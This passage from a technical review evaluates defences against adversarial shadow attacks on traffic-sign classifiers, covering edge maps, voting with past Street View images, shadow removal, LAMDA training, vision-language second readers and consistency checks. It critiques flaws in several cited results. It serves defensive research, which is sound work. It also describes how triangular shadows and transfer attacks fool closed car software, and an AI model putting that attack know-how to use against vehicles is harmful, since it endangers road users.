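The other version uses Canny edge detection, which marks places where brightness changes sharply. It identifies these changes using two thresholds calculated from the median brightness of the whole picture. In the example, shade reduces the brightness difference between background and digit from 160 to 60, so an edge detected in sunlight may be missed in shade. Wang, Mayor and colleagues therefore expected edge maps to do worse than threshold maps in dark shadows.

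The table shows the share of GTSRB signs that resisted the attack. The figures for the two maps are averages over five trials.

| k | No defence | Random-shadow training | Threshold map | Edge map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.63% | 15.89% | 73.82% | 75.41% |
| 0.43 | 9.53% | 28.38% | 76.63% | 78.02% |
| 0.70 | 33.27% | 55.30% | 78.57% | 85.46% |

Results with edge maps depended more on how dark the shadow was, but they were better than results with threshold maps at all twelve values of k. Results with threshold maps hardly improved as the shadow got paler, perhaps because the line at the shadow's edge stayed the same.

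Clean accuracy was about 98%, roughly one percentage point lower than without the defence. The network needs only a new first layer, but training is slow because the training set is four times as large. It contains the original images, copies with random shadows, copies that are rotated, sheared or shifted, and copies with both changes. Some of the improvement over plain shadow training may therefore come from the rotated, sheared or shifted copies rather than from the map.

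The evidence that edge maps make the search harder is weaker than it looks. Wang, Mayor and colleagues report an average of 456 queries for edge maps at k = 0.43 and 126 for shadow training. But the row they label as shadow training matches the 2022 figures for the undefended network, apart from two swapped digits. Zhong and colleagues report 465 for the shadow-trained GTSRB-CNN, so a successful attack took about as many queries with either defence.

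The attacker could adapt in this test too, because the search used the defended network's own scores. But the search used only triangles. Shadows with more sides would add more lines to the map and might fool the network more often.

The defence could work better or worse on real shadows than on simulated ones. A simulated shadow darkens the camera noise along with the sign, while a real one leaves the camera less light and so relatively more noise, which can break up the outline of a digit in the map. On the other hand, the edge of a real shadow can spread over several pixels, and such a gradual change may leave no clear line in the map, which would help the defence. Wang, Mayor and colleagues call the robustness they achieved insufficient for critical tasks such as sign recognition, since more than a fifth of the signs still fail at k = 0.43.

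### Testing the bound on pixel changes

Some defences come with a proof that the label cannot change as long as no pixel value changes by more than a limit ε. To connect shadows with this work, Wang, Mayor and colleagues derived such a limit for the shadow attack:

largest change in any RGB value ≤ ‖M‖ · 100(1 − k)

M is meant to be a matrix that converts LAB to RGB, and its norm, ‖M‖, is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change. The limit on lightness, 100(1 − k), is correct, but no matrix can perform this conversion because it involves cubing and then a gamma curve.

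A white pixel shows the error. A matrix that turns L = 100 into RGB values of 255 must add 2.55 to each value for every unit of L. At k = 0.43, white's lightness falls by 57, so the matrix would lower each RGB value by 57 × 2.55 ≈ 145. The real conversion lowers each value by about 153, from 255 to 102. The error is larger for a stop-sign red with RGB values of 200, 40 and 50, whose lightness falls by about 25. At 2.55 per unit, its red value would drop by 64, but it actually drops by 78. The printed limit may still be high enough, because ‖M‖ also includes the effect of the A and B channels, which the shadow does not change, but the proof does not establish this.

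Even a correct limit of this size could not support a guarantee. Every pixel value from 0 to 255 is within 128 of a medium grey, so a limit of 145 lets an attacker turn any sign into the same plain grey square, which no classifier can label correctly for every sign. In a later workshop version, Wang, Mayor and colleagues remark that changes this large, made with a standard attack, completely destroy the image.

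They tested that attack, the fast gradient sign method, with a much smaller limit of 0.007 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 2 steps out of 255. Without a defence, 37.40% of signs resisted it, compared with 85.31% with adversarial training alone and 91.47% with edge maps, so most of the gain here came from training. Against a stronger attack, Carlini-Wagner, no defence kept more than 23.15% of signs safe.

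Simulated shadows have such a simple shape that a guarantee could instead come from checking every triangle. A 32 by 32 picture has about 178 million triangles with corners on its pixels. At 100,000 classifications a second, a computer could check them all for one value of k in about half an hour per sign. If none changed the classification, this would prove that the picture resists the formula's triangles at that k, but not that the sign resists real shadows.

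### Voting with past Street View pictures

In *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification*, Etim and Szefer propose checking the current picture of a sign against older Street View pictures of it. The car uses its position to fetch three older pictures, classifies them along with the current one and accepts the most common label. It could fetch and classify the old pictures before reaching the sign, so the method adds little delay.

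The researchers tested the vote on the five Street View signs with painted shadows, and it corrected all five. A LISA-CNN trained with random shadows corrected only the stop and yield signs. It gave the other three the same wrong labels as the undefended network, even though the researchers had not searched for new shadows to fool it.

The vote was bound to make these five corrections. Etim and Szefer had already found that the network labelled all 15 old pictures correctly, so each sign had three correct votes out of four. The current picture could not change the result, even if the attacker had covered the sign completely.

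For the same reason, the method misreads a sign that has really changed. If a road authority lowers a limit from 35 to 25, the three old pictures outvote the new sign and the car reads 35. One new Street View picture ties the vote at two each, and a second gives the new limit a majority. Successive pictures of the five test signs were taken between eight months and almost three years apart, so the error could last for years.

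Etim and Szefer suggest a warning when the current label differs from the past ones, though they admit that the sign may really have changed. The warning would be more useful than the vote, because the car could slow down or ask the driver to check. New signs have no old pictures, and some countries have no Street View. The automatic service often returned pictures with too little detail, so the researchers took some screenshots by hand.

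An adaptive attacker would have to change the old pictures or make the car fetch pictures of a different sign. Etim and Szefer assume that the attacker can do neither, and they explicitly rule out false GPS signals. If so, a real shadow should work no better than a painted one, since the vote does not depend on how the current sign looks. A map that stores the speed limit would offer much the same protection with far less data.

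### Removing the shadow first

Another approach is to repair the picture before classifying it. This seems well suited to shadows, because shade dims a matte sign without changing its pattern. Software could find the shaded area and brighten it, but it would have to distinguish black digits from shade. A badly repaired shadow edge could also leave a line across the sign.

The survey *Single-Image Shadow Removal Using Deep Learning* (2024) covers both the shadow attack and networks that remove shadows, but does not describe using those networks to defend against the attack. It also reports that researchers have fooled the removal networks with pixel changes that are weaker in the shade than in lit areas, because people would notice them more easily in the shade. That attack requires access to the image file. Someone who can only cast a shadow on the sign with a piece of cardboard would need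 a shadow that the network fails to remove, or removes in a way that damages the digits.

SafeSign, from *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), repairs images of signs that an attacker has lit with patches of light. One network generates signs with simulated patches, and another learns to reconstruct the originals by combining several views. SafeSign can run in front of an existing classifier without changing it. It is trained on simulated light patches, so it would need new training data for shadows. Combining views would also help less against a cast shadow than against a passing obstruction, because the shadow covers the same part of the sign in every view.

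### Training guided by descriptions of signs

LAMDA, the training method in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, uses no shadows at all. A vision-language model first describes the signs in the training set, for example as an octagonal red sign. A text encoder then turns the descriptions and the names of the signs into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The classifier learns from three sources at once:

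total loss = L_CE + λ · L_align + μ · L_proto

L_CE is the ordinary classification error. L_align is low when the network's internal features for an image match the description of the right sign. L_proto uses the similarity between sign names to give the network graded targets, instead of treating every wrong label as equally wrong. Both weights, λ and μ, were 1 in the main tests. After training, the developer removes the text components, so the classifier runs as fast as before.

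The table shows the share of shadowed images that four networks labelled correctly.

| Network | GTSRB, ordinary training | GTSRB, LAMDA | LISA, ordinary training | LISA, LAMDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 61.4% | 73.9% | 61.6% | 66.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 56.7% | 65.9% | 58.4% | 64.8% |
| Swin-T | 71.1% | 74.4% | 60.5% | 65.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.1% | 76.3% | 60.2% | 70.3% |

The attacker could not adapt the shadows to each network, because the researchers designed them to fool GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN and then tested every other network on the same images. These percentages are therefore not comparable with the 78% for edge maps, which were tested against shadows from a new search. The paper leaves attacks that target the defended network to future work.

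In the columns for ordinary training, shadows designed for one network made a different one fail on 29% to 43% of the images, including a few that it would have misread without the shadow. This is some of the best evidence on transfer attacks with shadows, which are the only kind of attack available against a car with closed software.

When the researchers replaced the descriptions with unrelated text, ResNet-18's accuracy on shadowed GTSRB images fell by 6.4 percentage points instead of rising by 12.5, which suggests that the descriptions matter. However, LAMDA also raised all four networks to 99.99% accuracy on clean GTSRB images, and a score that high and uniform should be checked independently.

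The same experiments included nine common defences, none of which helped consistently. On GTSRB, JPEG compression lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on shadowed images by 11.8 points, and a median filter, which smooths out isolated pixels, lowered it by 12.8. Both remove fine detail, which can erase faint pixel noise, but they leave a large dark region like a shadow in place and make the digits less sharp. Randomly resizing and padding the picture lowered accuracy by 29.4 points. JPEG compression did improve ViT-B/16's accuracy on LISA by 7.2 points.

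For a physical test, the researchers taped two printed bars to a 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances, up to about 4.6 metres. The four networks gave the right label in 6 of 16 cases with ordinary training and in 12 of 16 with LAMDA. They tested only one sign and one printed attack, and did not repeat the test with a shadow.

### A vision-language model as a second reader

A car could also run a vision-language model alongside its usual classifier. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) trained six such models to name GTSRB signs. Before this training, the models named at most 31% correctly. The best of them, NVILA-8B, when also trained for lane keeping and vehicle detection, correctly named 99.1% of clean signs and 91.1% of shadowed ones. Shadows reduced the accuracy of two ordinary classifiers much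 more, from 94.9% to 55.8% for YOLOv5-cls and from 96.2% to 23.1% for ViT-small.

All six vision-language models lost about 8 to 16 points of accuracy in shadow. MohajerAnsari and colleagues do not report searching for shadows that would fool these particular models, so the results do not show how the models would perform against an adaptive attacker. Resistance to shadows also may not extend to other changes of lighting. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, coloured light fooled CLIP models far more often than simulated shadows did.

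Adversarial training, tried for comparison, raised accuracy on attacked images to 69% for YOLOv5-cls and 60% for ViT-small, but lowered their clean accuracy to 74% and 68%. Zhong and colleagues' training with random shadows had lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the term "adversarial training" covers procedures with very different effects on clean accuracy. The later paper also misquotes Zhong and colleagues' 2022 results, giving GTSRB-CNN's accuracy under attack as 1.77%, the figure for LISA-CNN, instead of 9.53%. This makes the gain from shadow training on GTSRB look like 24 points when it was 16.

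The main drawbacks are speed and memory use. NVILA took 80 milliseconds per image, within the 100 that the researchers give as a typical target, but it ran on a data-centre graphics processor. LLaVA-7B took 851 milliseconds. The models occupied between 6 and 26 gigabytes of memory. Storing LLaVA-7B's numbers less precisely, a common way to save memory, slowed it to more than two seconds per image at 8 bits and almost 12 seconds at 4 bits.

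The proposed design sends both readings to the car's planning software but doesn't specify what the software should do when they differ. If the software always used the vision-language model's reading, the ordinary classifier would be pointless. Slowing the car at every disagreement would cause false alarms whenever either model made a mistake.

### Comparing frames, cameras and tasks

Consistency checks work best when an attack affects only part of what the car records. *AD$^2$* trains a detector on pictures from three cameras with overlapping views, taken at two successive moments. The detector could catch a shadow that an intruder digitally paints into one camera's images, because the neighbouring camera would show the same sign without it. But every camera records a shadow physically cast on the sign, and the shadow stays there from frame to frame, so the detector could miss it.

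Checking that labels stay consistent over time has the same weakness. *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses whole sequences and more than one field of view. Such a system can reject brief errors, but the painted shadows in MohajerAnsari and colleagues' sequence attack often caused errors in nearly every frame. If those wrong labels agree with one another, they pass the consistency check.

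*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the outputs of models that do different tasks. One model draws boxes around objects, another marks the pixels that belong to each object, and a disagreement between them raises an alarm. The researchers printed a stop sign designed to fool the box-drawing model and drove a test vehicle towards it from 50 metres away. At 25 and 20 metres, the box-drawing model missed the sign but the other model found it, and the detection system running in the vehicle reported the attack.

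This test used a real camera and vehicle, but the printed pattern targeted only one of the two models. A shadow also causes a different kind of error, where both models could agree that a speed limit sign is present while the classifier reads 25 as 35. The second model would have to read the number too to catch this, and an adaptive attacker could search for a triangular shadow that fools both.

Zimmer and colleagues try to detect the attack. Their infrared patterns add many small shapes to a sign, so they count the shapes with a segmentation model and raise an alarm when the count exceeds a set limit. They tested this on about 2,100 photographs of real signs, most taken from a moving vehicle, with and without the infrared patterns. A triangular shadow adds only one large shape and perhaps splits a few digits, so it would probably stay below the limit. Lowering the limit would catch more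 adversarial shadows, but it would also raise alarms for the shadows of branches and poles, which are far more common.
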